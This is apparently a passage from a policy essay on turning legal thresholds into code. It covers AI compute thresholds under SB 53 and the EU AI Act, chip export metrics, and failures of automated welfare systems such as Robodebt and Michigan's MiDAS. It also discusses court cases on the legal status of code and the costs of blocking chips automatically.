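The simplest change is to replace 10^26 with 10^25, which requires editing one character. This would also match the EU's number, though not its method of counting. The faster developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, the sooner the new threshold would become outdated. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed threshold will eventually miss efficient new models while still covering inefficient old ones, and uses a rule of thumb that efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, developers would need about 53 months to cut compute tenfold,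 which would cancel out the change.

Other estimates are much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate a gain of about sixfold a year, enough for a tenfold saving in compute in just over 15 months. If that is more accurate, a legislature that reviewed the threshold annually would have to change it at almost every review.

A lower threshold is also harder to enforce. At the speeds used earlier, 16,000 H100 chips take about six months to perform 10^26 operations, and 1,600 can perform 10^25 in the same time. Inspectors would have to account for many more small clusters.

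#### Revenue and spending

Revenue has the advantage that accountants already measure it. SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's figure, so a company knows whether it meets the revenue test before it trains anything. The Assembly added the test to spare small companies. The threshold was $100 million in its July 2025 committee analysis, and by September the California State Assembly (2025) had raised it to $500 million.

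But a company's revenue doesn't show how capable its models are. A start-up that has raised $5 billion and sold almost nothing could train one of the world's most capable models and remain below the revenue threshold. When a law combines revenue with compute, as SB 53 does, the revenue test can only exempt companies from the law's heaviest duties and can't bring in a model that the compute test missed. Anthropic's proposal is sensible in this respect, because a threshold of 10^25 limited to large developers would cover more of their models without covering every university and start-up that trains at that scale.

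A threshold based on computing spending would cover the rich start-up, but that spending is hard to calculate. A developer that rents chips can add up its invoices, but one that owns them has to spread the purchase price over several years and divide it between training and serving customers, and each choice changes the total. The cost of a single training run also falls as methods improve, so it would drift much as the operation count does. A company's total research spending might be a more stable measure, since it includes the experiments that make individual runs cheaper.

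California still has to decide which companies SB 53 should cover. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists this among the open choices in putting the law into practice.

#### Capability tests

A law meant to cover capable models could test for capability directly. Ho and colleagues built a statistical scale that includes both models and benchmarks, so two models' scores can be compared even if the models weren't given the same tests. The scale makes no assumption about how capability depends on compute. A legislature could write "a score above 150" into a statute, and comparing a model's score with that threshold would take one line of code.

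The score is difficult to produce. A model can be tested only after it has been trained, so a developer cannot know in advance whether it will be covered. Results also vary with the tools, instructions and computing time the model gets during the test, and a developer who wanted a low score could put little effort into the testing. The statute would have to specify all of these conditions, then replace the benchmarks as models became too capable for them. Testing a dangerous capability can even cause harm, as it did in July, when the break-in began as a test of hacking skill.

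#### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

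Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own loss curve and several objections to using loss this way. The measure leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can move the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. And a limit might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives figures that show how large the first problem is:

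| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule covering every model with a loss below 0.89 would include GPT-4.5 but exclude o3, the most capable of the four. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

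Even the comparison with 0.89 makes sense only within one company. Each laboratory measures loss on its own code, so, as oaoage explains, outsiders can compare how steeply the curves fall but not the loss values. A regulator could fix this by choosing a common test text, keeping it secret so that nobody could train on it, and running every model on it before reinforcement learning began. That would require access to the developer's most closely guarded files. Kaplan favours combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would probably describe the risk better, but it would add disputes about how to calculate each measure.

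### The European threshold since August 2026

The EU's lower threshold should make the error that Anthropic described less likely. A model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations is outside SB 53's definition, but is presumed to have high-impact capabilities under the AI Act. Models trained with "considerably" less than 10^26 operations could still fall on either side of the EU threshold.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short a time to judge how well this works, and providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers notify the Commission privately, so outsiders cannot count the notifications or see which rebuttals succeeded. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models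 with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A programmer can use the list to find the correct output for each model on it, but not the compute total behind the classification.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

American export rules have applied numerical tests to AI chips since October 2022. These are much easier to check than a training run, because every unit of a chip has the same specifications and the exporter knows them before the sale. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

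TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved, and the format that gives the highest result decides the chip's TPP. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a figure that already includes the doubling, so its TPP is

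989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

An H100 performs twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but its TPP stays the same because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. The EU's count of training compute doesn't weight operations by bit length, so a developer who switches H100s from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and keeps them equally busy reaches 10^25 operations in half the time.

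The 2022 rule controlled a chip if it scored at least 4,800 on this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia needed to lower only one of these figures to avoid the controls, so it sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but slower connections.

| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Controlled under the 2022 test? | Controlled under the 2023 test? |
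|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips just outside the export limits. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is well below both the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk and the American states' 10^26 threshold, yet V3 was one of the strongest open models of its time.

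In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped connection speed from the test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a manufacturer could have split a large chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and let the buyer link them together. A chip with a TPP of only 1,700 and an area of 250 square millimetres now needs a licence, because its density of 6.8 is above the strictest limit of 5.92.

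Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay below the licensing threshold. Its TPP is 2,368, and a chip of its density needs a licence at 2,400 or above. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which makes it well suited to inference, where a model generates answers word by word. The rule was based on arithmetic performance, which matters most for training, but developers were shifting more of their computing to inference. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for chips that matched its memory or connection speed, then let sales resume later that year.

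The rewritten test also includes a non-numerical condition, whether a chip was "designed or marketed" for data centres. Chips that were not are exempt from most of the controls if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, was above that limit, so the company released a slightly slower version for China, the 4090 D. A program can read a chip's speed from a data sheet, but deciding whether the chip was designed for data centres raises the same questions about purpose as the AI laws do.

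Chip limits and training thresholds have therefore failed in different ways. Nvidia designed chips to fall just below each limit, but nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models under 10^26 operations to avoid SB 53, and greater efficiency was worth having regardless of the law. Regulators can respond to a deliberate redesign by restricting whatever it preserved, as the Commerce Department did in 2023. If ordinary progress moves models below a threshold, however, there is no particular loophole to close, so regulators have to keep changing the threshold.

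In January 2026, the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on chip sales to China. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, it now reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800, while its newer B200 exceeds both. Exporters also have to meet other conditions, including independent testing and adequate supply for American customers. A program could check the two figures against the limits to determine which kind of review applies, but an official would still have to decide whether to grant the licence.

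## Errors in government systems that applied rules automatically

For decades, welfare agencies have used software to apply legal rules to thousands of cases. When these systems failed, lawsuits, audits and public inquiries often recorded what went wrong. AI laws cover too few companies to provide similar evidence.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, pays many benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government ran a program known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010. It used tax office records of what employers had paid people over a year or part of one. According to *Statement of Agreed Facts* (Federal Court of Australia, 2019), the program spread the total evenly over the period and treated the average as the person's actual income in every fortnight.

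```
Law:       entitlement depends on income in that fortnight
Robodebt:  entitlement depends on total income / number of fortnights
```

Suppose a benefit pays $450 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $400 in that fortnight. Three people each earn $15,600 in a year and claim the benefit for 13 of the year's 26 fortnights. All three report no earnings while claiming, so each receives the full $450 a fortnight.

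| When the person worked | True overpayment | Overpayment based on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Only before claiming, at $1,200 a fortnight | $0 | $1,300 |
| All year, at $600 a fortnight | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| Only while claiming, at $1,200 a fortnight | $5,200 | $1,300 |

All three average $600 a fortnight, so the calculation gives them the same debt. But the first person reported honestly and owes nothing, while the third would repay only a quarter of what they owe. Peter Whiteford, who analysed recipients' incomes for the later public inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that averaging is especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

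The former student was Deanna Amato, who earned $24,811 at a café in the year to June 2012 and qualified for a student benefit from March. The department calculated her fortnightly income as

$24,811 ÷ 366 × 14 ≈ $949.05

and decided in 2018 that it had overpaid her $2,924.28. It added a penalty of $291.10. Its letters went to an address she had left in 2014. She learned of the debt from her accountant in January 2019, after the government had taken her $1,709.87 tax refund.

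An officer checked the result by searching Amato's file and phoning her twice before confirming the debt. But under the manual, the officer could not use the fortnightly earnings she had reported in 2012 unless someone verified them in a conversation with her. When she called in February 2019, another officer corrected a wrong start date and reduced the debt to $2,504.42, but still used the average. The department asked her employer and bank for records only after she sued. It then found that it had overpaid her $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her $486.64 over two others.

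The government gave in that November, shortly before the hearing. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) says the Federal Court made its orders with both sides' agreement after the government conceded the point about averaging. The Canberra Times reported that the government also accepted that the penalty was unlawful. Carney (2019) pointed out that legal experts had explained the flaw three years earlier.

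The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, published its report in July 2023. A summary of its findings states that the way the program averaged incomes was inaccurate and did not comply with the law. According to the Law Society Journal, officials had averaged incomes before Robodebt, but relatively rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the program's legality.

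Robodebt raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and that a 2020 class action settlement was worth $1.2 billion. Most of the settlement was probably refunds and cancelled debts, because the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that $112 million was for interest and legal costs.

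In June 2026, the court approved a further $548.5 million in the Robodebt class action, including $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. In August, a company that had funded the lawsuit appealed over its payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). In September, Parliament passed a bill to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

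### Colorado's wrong rules

In September 2004, Colorado launched a computer system to determine eligibility for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) and other benefits. State programmers wrote tables of rules, and a contractor built the software that applied them. The legal scholar Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between its launch and April 2007. Three of them show how different the effects could be:

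| Rule as written | Rule as coded | Invented case | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain income and asset limits do not apply to patients with breast or cervical cancer | The limits apply | A patient earns $100 more than the limit | She loses Medicaid |
| College students must work 20 hours a week to get food stamps | They need not | A student works 5 hours | The student gets food stamps unlawfully |
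| Phone charges count as a household expense | They do not | A household pays $30 a month for its phone | It loses $9 a month, if food stamps fall by 30 cents per dollar of income after expenses |

Citron warns that less visible errors could have stayed hidden if the whole system had failed less dramatically. A patient who loses health insurance has good reason to complain, but the household might never notice the missing $9, and the student would be unlikely to report the mistake.

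Even obvious errors took a long time to fix. A newspaper described the cancer problem in May 2005, but programmers did not correct the rule until March 2007. Meanwhile, staff entered false data to get around the system's mistakes, and officials issued 5,943 pages of workarounds. Colorado had tested the system in a few counties for only 20 days before using it statewide, and the contractor had not tested whether the coded rules matched policy.

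Colorado's benefits system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Recipients brought a class action, and the state auditor found at least one error in 72 percent of a sample of food-stamp applications. The federal government, which pays for food stamps, sought to recover the overpayments. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that the state repaid $9.4 million in 2008 because of processing errors.

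In 2019, the federal health department's inspector general was still finding system and coding errors in Colorado's Medicaid decisions (HHS OIG, 2019). Colorado replied that it had already found and fixed them. *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (Colorado Center on Law and Policy, 2025) shows that the state was still using the system in December 2025. A 2026 law from the Colorado General Assembly requires a redesign of benefits delivery, including replacement of the existing technology, by July 2028.

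### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties, often without staff involvement. A fraud finding required both an overpayment and intent to defraud. MiDAS had records of wages and claims, but no direct evidence of intent.

The agency also used averages to decide whether people had worked while claiming. Employers reported wages for each three-month quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week for seven weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining six weeks. The average is

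$7,000 ÷ 13 ≈ $538 a week

so the claimant appears to have hidden $538 in each week of unemployment. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 percent of reversals in one group of cases to this practice, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed.

The agency then reviewed every fraud penalty from the period that nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

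| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All reviewed cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

A better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier, partial review. Michigan Building Trades (2017) reports that the agency had by then examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965.

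These figures don't measure what share of people had done nothing wrong. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. It also reversed findings based on averages unless the employer supplied weekly wages, so some reversals reflect missing evidence. The lower rate for cases with an investigator may mean that investigators caught mistakes or that they received different kinds of cases. Investigators still left thousands of unsupported findings in place.

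Michigan's Auditor General found that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, Michigan Public (2016) reported. But many people never received notice of the accusation, and those who did had 30 days to contest it. Appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7 percent of the total. The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings after 22 months. It finished its review two years later and refunded about $20.8 million.

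### Auditing a benefits checker from outside

Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" website told households which benefits they could probably get, before they filled in a full application. Its answers were only advice, so households had no official decision to appeal when an answer was wrong. The state refused to release the source code. *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (Escher and Banovic, 2020) tested the tool without it.

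Escher and Banovic created 68,983 realistic households, mostly from census data, and used a script to enter each one into the website. A researcher trained in law and computer science separately encoded the eligibility rules. They then compared the website's answers with those from the encoded rules. For two benefits, they used a narrow and a broad version of the rules, partly because the website did not ask for every relevant fact.

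| Benefit | Eligible according to the website | Eligible according to the researchers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised child care | 0 | 3,198 to 4,641 |
| Food stamps | 21,071 | 21,568 to 26,945 |
| Free or cheaper school meals | 4,230 | 3,310 |

In one test family, two parents earned $39,000 between them and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. Food-stamp rules exclude the earnings of a schoolchild who lives with a parent, so the family's income was below the $41,200 limit for four people. The website counted the son's wages, which brought the total to $44,000, and classed the family as ineligible. A researcher exposed the faulty rule by changing the son's wages to zero, which changed the result. The website also made the opposite error when it classed a family of five earning $828,500 as eligible for cheaper school meals, although the limit was $55,815.

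The researchers' code was also an interpretation of the rules, and the official manuals were not always reliable. One still described a cash benefit that had ended the month before the test. The audit used artificial households, so it cannot show how many real families the website misled.

### Mistakes and decisions

Robodebt's error was an encoding error, as was Michigan's averaging. The program replaced actual income with an average as a matter of procedure, so it applied a different rule from the one in the law. This could be mistaken for a measurement error because the formula for the benefit was right and the income put into it was wrong, but the wrong income didn't come from misreading payslips.

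| System | What went wrong | Kind of error | Mistake or decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Average income replaced actual income | Encoding error | Decision |
| Colorado | Tables contained the wrong conditions | Encoding error | Mostly mistakes |
| Colorado | Programmers added cost-of-living changes late | Divergence | Delay |
| Michigan | Average wages replaced weekly wages | Encoding error | Decision |
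| Michigan | The system issued fraud findings without evidence of intent | Unevaluable term, treated as true | Decision to do without staff |
| Pennsylvania | The website counted a schoolchild's wages | Encoding error | Unknown |

None of these is a proxy error like SB 53's, because applying the law as written would have avoided the harm.

The department's written instructions for Robodebt called for averaging, so looking for programming mistakes would not have stopped it. A second team of programmers working from those instructions would have produced the same debts. Somebody had to compare the instructions with the Act and have the power to stop the program when they did not match. In Colorado, by contrast, a lawyer checking the tables against the regulations could have found many of the errors before launch. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) concludes that wrong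 rules usually entered American benefits systems through mistakes or inattention.

It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. The share of unemployed people receiving benefits in Michigan fell from 40 percent to 27 percent by 2019. Steve Gray, a claimants' advocate who helped to expose MiDAS and later ran the agency, told Bridge Michigan that the low rate was "baked into the system". But two years before MiDAS began, the state had also passed laws restricting eligibility, so the software was not the only possible cause.

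### What the cases cannot show

These cases are good evidence of how encodings fail and whom they hurt, but poor evidence of how often they fail, because investigations usually follow scandals. Citron's count of 900 wrong rules can't give an error rate without the total number of rules in the system.

Food-stamp error rates are more useful for this purpose because reviewers sample cases whether or not anyone has complained. Colorado's rate was about 2.9 percent before the new system and 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national average was about 5.5 percent. The increase suggests the launch made decisions worse. But these rates also include mistakes by staff and applicants, and they come from one state's unusually bad launch.

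Future errors could be harder to count. Citron's evidence included release notes in which Colorado's programmers described each correction. Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that understaffed state agencies are now trying AI for benefits decisions, and that one agency claims its system "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules. If nobody wrote down the rules the system learned, auditors would have to infer them from its answers, as Escher and Banovic did.

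### Who would notice an error in an AI rule?

Complaints and lawsuits helped expose all three large failures, although officials often took years to respond. Complaints mostly reveal errors that hurt the person who receives the result. Outsiders can sometimes find other errors, as the researchers who read OpenFisca's published code did, but only if they can read or test the code.

Suppose a regulator's program for the EU threshold mistakenly counts failed experiments and omits private synthetic data. One developer's true total is 9 × 10^24 operations, but failed experiments raise the program's figure to 1.1 × 10^25. Another developer's true total is 1.2 × 10^25, but the program leaves out 3 × 10^24 operations used to generate synthetic data, giving 9 × 10^24.

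The first developer's lawyers would probably call within days. The second developer would get a favorable answer and might not know it was wrong. The people the law is meant to protect would see neither calculation. If the regulator corrected only the errors that developers complained about, the program would gradually become more lenient, even if the original errors had been evenly balanced.

The federal government had a financial reason to look for food stamp overpayments, but an AI regulator has no comparable payments to check. A competitor might suspect that a model is above the threshold, but would not have the developer's records. An employee might have those records, but would have to recognise the mistake and be willing to report it.

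The regulator could look for these errors itself by recalculating a random sample of the "below the threshold" results from the original records. With so few developers, it might be able to recalculate every result. It could also adapt Escher and Banovic's method by running invented developers through the program after every change and comparing the results with answers lawyers had worked out from the law. This test would catch both mistakes in the example, but it would not catch a real developer's false log, because the invented cases come with correct facts.

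## What happens when code and legal text disagree

A regulator that finds a mistake in its program also has to deal with the developers who relied on it. Suppose the program returned "no report due" for a developer that the law required to report. Whether the developer is in breach depends on the program's legal status.

### Four kinds of legal status

| Status | Example | Effect of a wrong "no report due" |
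|---|---|---|
| Aid with no legal force | A law firm's online calculator | The developer is in breach, though it may have a claim against the firm |
| Guidance people may rely on | An official calculator, with a statute that protects its users from penalties | The duty exists, but the regulator cannot punish the developer for the time it relied on the answer |
| Evidence of meaning | Code that the drafters published with the bill | A court may consult the code, then decides for itself |
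| Law | Code that the legislature enacted | The developer obeyed one version of the law and broke the other |

If code is only evidence of what a law means, it matters where the text is ambiguous. For example, the state AI laws do not settle whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward their thresholds. If a legislature had published code that included this compute, a judge could take that as evidence of the drafters' intent. But if the code tested for 10^25 operations where the statute clearly sets the threshold at 10^26, the judge would probably treat the code's number as a typing error.

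Mohun and Roberts include traceability and appealability in their principles for official encodings, so they expect people to challenge results. They leave open how governments should manage versions and correct errors. Andrew Le Sueur, a British legal scholar whom Diver quotes, would treat the app that produces individual decisions as the law, because it governs the citizen's dealings with the state. He wants such programs to be under democratic control, as other legislation is.

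Diver, who wrote for a research project led by the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, thinks an encoding should never have legal effect. Suppose a court rules on a point that the official code left open. The judges write in ordinary language, and a programmer, probably working for the executive, has to interpret the ruling to update the code. If someone disputes the update, the case goes back to court. If the code had the force of law, the programmer's interpretation would take precedence over the ruling itself. Diver also suggests that code should perhaps not resemble legal prose, because people might mistake it for the law. Catala's designers made their code resemble legal prose so that lawyers could check it.

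Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes reached a similar view in a New Zealand report on "legislation as code". They argued that enacting laws in code would endanger the country's constitutional arrangements (New Zealand Law Foundation, *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future*, 2021) by weakening the courts and giving the executive too much power (Scoop, *'Legislation Should Not Be Code, But Law As Code Is The Future'*). They still see encodings as useful tools, and want New Zealand to redraft its main planning statute with rules-as-code methods.

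An article in The Conversation (2020) adds that people have a right to follow the law as a court would read it, even if the government's code contains a different reading. This right is weaker in practice, since a company that ignores the official program risks losing in court.

The case against giving code the force of law is strong because a legislature that amended the text but forgot the code would leave two contradictory laws in force. But denying code legal force does not protect people who follow it, or people whose benefits depend on it.

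### A program that matched an unlawful rule

The British government calculates Universal Credit, its main benefit for people on low incomes, by computer each month. In 2020, many claimants with children lost 63 pence of benefit for every pound they earned above a "work allowance". *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors*, a 2020 Court of Appeal case, concerned four working mothers whose paydays fell close to the start of their monthly assessment periods.

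Danielle Johnson, who served school dinners, earned £472 a month and received it on the last working day. Because she had claimed on 31 August, each of her periods began on the last day of a month. In 2018, 30 June was a Saturday, so a worker with her dates would have received May's pay on 31 May and June's on 29 June, both in the same period. The next period would have contained no pay at all. With the 2020 work allowance of £292, the deductions over two periods are:

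- one salary in each: 2 × 0.63 × (£472 − £292) = £226.80
- two salaries, then none: 0.63 × (£944 − £292) = £410.76

The claimant loses £183.96 because she cannot use the allowance in the month without pay. The problem recurred several times a year and may have affected 85,000 people.

The regulation based earnings "in respect of" a period on the amounts received in that period. A lower court had held that those words allowed an adjustment when a salary belonged to another month, so the software had misapplied the regulation. The Court of Appeal disagreed, with some reluctance. The same regulation covered tradesmen with advance payments and salespeople with occasional bonuses, and its drafters had intended a computer to calculate earnings without an official deciding which month each payment belonged to. The judges therefore treated the aim of automating the benefit, but not the program itself,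 as evidence of what the regulation meant.

The code correctly encoded the regulations, but the claimants still won. The court held that no reasonable minister would have refused to make an exception for such a predictable problem. Officials had argued that rebuilding the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million and that correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half. Lady Justice Rose was not persuaded. She thought programmers could make the computer detect when two similar salaries fell in one period because a weekend or bank holiday had brought a payday forward, and count the second in the next period. Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* attributes the double counting to the design of the computer system, whereas the court found the legal fault in the regulations. The two accounts are compatible, because officials had designed the regulations with the computer in mind.

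The fault was a proxy error, which usually only lawmakers can correct. The court could intervene here because a minister had made the regulations under powers from Parliament. British courts can review such regulations for irrationality, but they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament on that ground. A number set by a regulator may likewise be easier to challenge than one in a statute.

The Johnson judgment also affected earlier calculations. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), a tribunal set aside four Universal Credit decisions from 2020 as unlawful, two of them made before the judgment.

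### A letter that was not a decision

In the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Joseph Pintarich lost money by trusting a computer-generated letter from the tax office. He owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The computer then produced a letter stating that the office would accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a sum it described as "inclusive of" interest.

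The officer had not read the letter or intended to mention interest. According to Accountants Daily, the system did not let officers change the wording or the interest calculation. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest.

All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that this payment would clear the whole debt. Two still ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a conclusion reached by a person and an outward act, such as sending a letter, and that the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest.

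Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that government computers already made decisions without any human mental process, and that an agency should not be able to disown a letter because its officer had meant something else. He also doubted the majority's expectation that such cases would be rare. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

Pintarich also argued that the letter was a contract, or that the tax office could not retract a statement he had relied on. He raised these arguments too late for the court to consider them, so they might succeed in another case. Under some Australian statutes, a computer's decision counts as the agency's own. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, argues for a "flexible, modern" reading of the word "decision".

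If courts applied the majority's test to fully automated notices, the notices might have no legal effect, because no one reaches a conclusion before the computer sends them. An AI developer that received an automated "no report due" notice would want a statute that made it binding on the regulator.

### Trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), by contrast, the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld a result that nobody had expected. B2C2 traded automatically on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for when the exchange listed too few orders to calculate a price.

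In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the orders on its exchange. As the remaining orders ran out, the exchange's software classed two customers as unable to cover their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

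Quoine's contract with its users made completed trades irreversible, and four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken it. Quoine had posted on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not given users enough notice to make this part of the contract.

The majority also rejected the argument that the trades were void because the customers had been mistaken. Both programs had worked as their programmers intended. The judges therefore asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken customer would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit such mistakes. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 against unexpected events.

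Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have allowed the reversal. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and his test was what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

Even the majority were enforcing a contract whose parties had agreed to trade by program, not treating code as law. They also left open the possibility of undoing trades by a programmer who meant to profit from other people's mistakes.

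### When participants had agreed that code governed

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network. In 2016 it raised ether worth about $150 million, on terms that gave its code priority over any description of it in words. The DAO paid out each withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance. That June, an attacker exploited this with a program that requested another payment each time one arrived, while the balance was still unchanged, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million.

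The attacker had a plausible claim to the money under the fund's terms, because the code had allowed every step. Most of the network nevertheless adopted new software in July that moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and continued the original record as Ethereum Classic.

Agreeing in advance that code would govern did not settle the dispute, because many participants had assumed that the code would work as described. A court in Singapore decided whether Quoine had the right to reverse the trades. The outcome in the DAO case depended on which software people chose to run. The same could happen with AI chips if one organisation controlled their software and no court had authority over that organisation.

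### Reporting and blocking

If software only reports suspected violations, a court can correct most errors afterwards, for example by ordering the regulator to withdraw a penalty. But software that blocks suspected violations does so before anyone hears the case.

Ansari describes proposals for chips with an allowance that shrinks with each authorised computation, and for tamper-proof caps that halt the chips at a fixed total. The developer would then have to persuade someone to restart them. Barraclough and colleagues raised a similar concern about a planned national internet filter in New Zealand. According to Scoop, they complained that nobody had yet written the procedures for challenging it.

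A judge who finds that a chip was wrongly blocked has to direct the order to whoever can authorise the chip to continue. If a foreign government or treaty body holds the necessary cryptographic key, a national court may have no power to compel that body to use it.

To compare the two kinds of error, suppose that chips cost $2 an hour. Stopping 30,000 of them for a ten-day dispute costs

30,000 × 24 × 10 × $2 = $14.4 million

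Let C be this cost, H the harm if an unlawful run goes ahead, and p the probability that the run is unlawful. Blocking has the lower expected cost if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + H).

| Harm from an unlawful run | Block if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| $1 million, such as the cost of a late report | 94% |
| $100 million | 13% |
| $1 billion | 1.4% |

The case for blocking therefore depends mostly on how much harm an unlawful run would do, which is the least certain of these figures. Stopping a run is hard to justify if the developer has only failed to file a form, but even a small probability that the resulting model would cause a catastrophe may be reason enough. Wrongly allowing a run can also be impossible to reverse, because no court can recall a model's parameters after someone has published them.

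The probability of a false alarm is uncertain too. In April 2026, Ansari found no published study of the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power consumption. Later studies have measured it in simulations and on individual chips, but a regulator would need the rate for whole data centres before relying on such a system to block anything.

### Who pays when the answer is "unknown"

When a program returns "unknown", the chip still has to continue or stop. Suppose this happens in 100 runs, five of them unlawful. If the default is to stop, the developers of the 95 lawful runs lose $14.4 million each, or about $1.37 billion in total. If the default is to continue, the public bears the harm from the five unlawful runs. Stopping is cheaper overall only if that harm averages more than about $274 million per run.

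The default for "unknown" results also affects how developers behave. They have a strong reason to keep complete records if "unknown" stops the chips, but a developer close to the threshold may prefer to leave a gap in its log if "unknown" lets the run continue. However, stopping every run with an "unknown" result would also punish developers for not knowing things they cannot yet know, such as whether they will later train on a batch of synthetic data.

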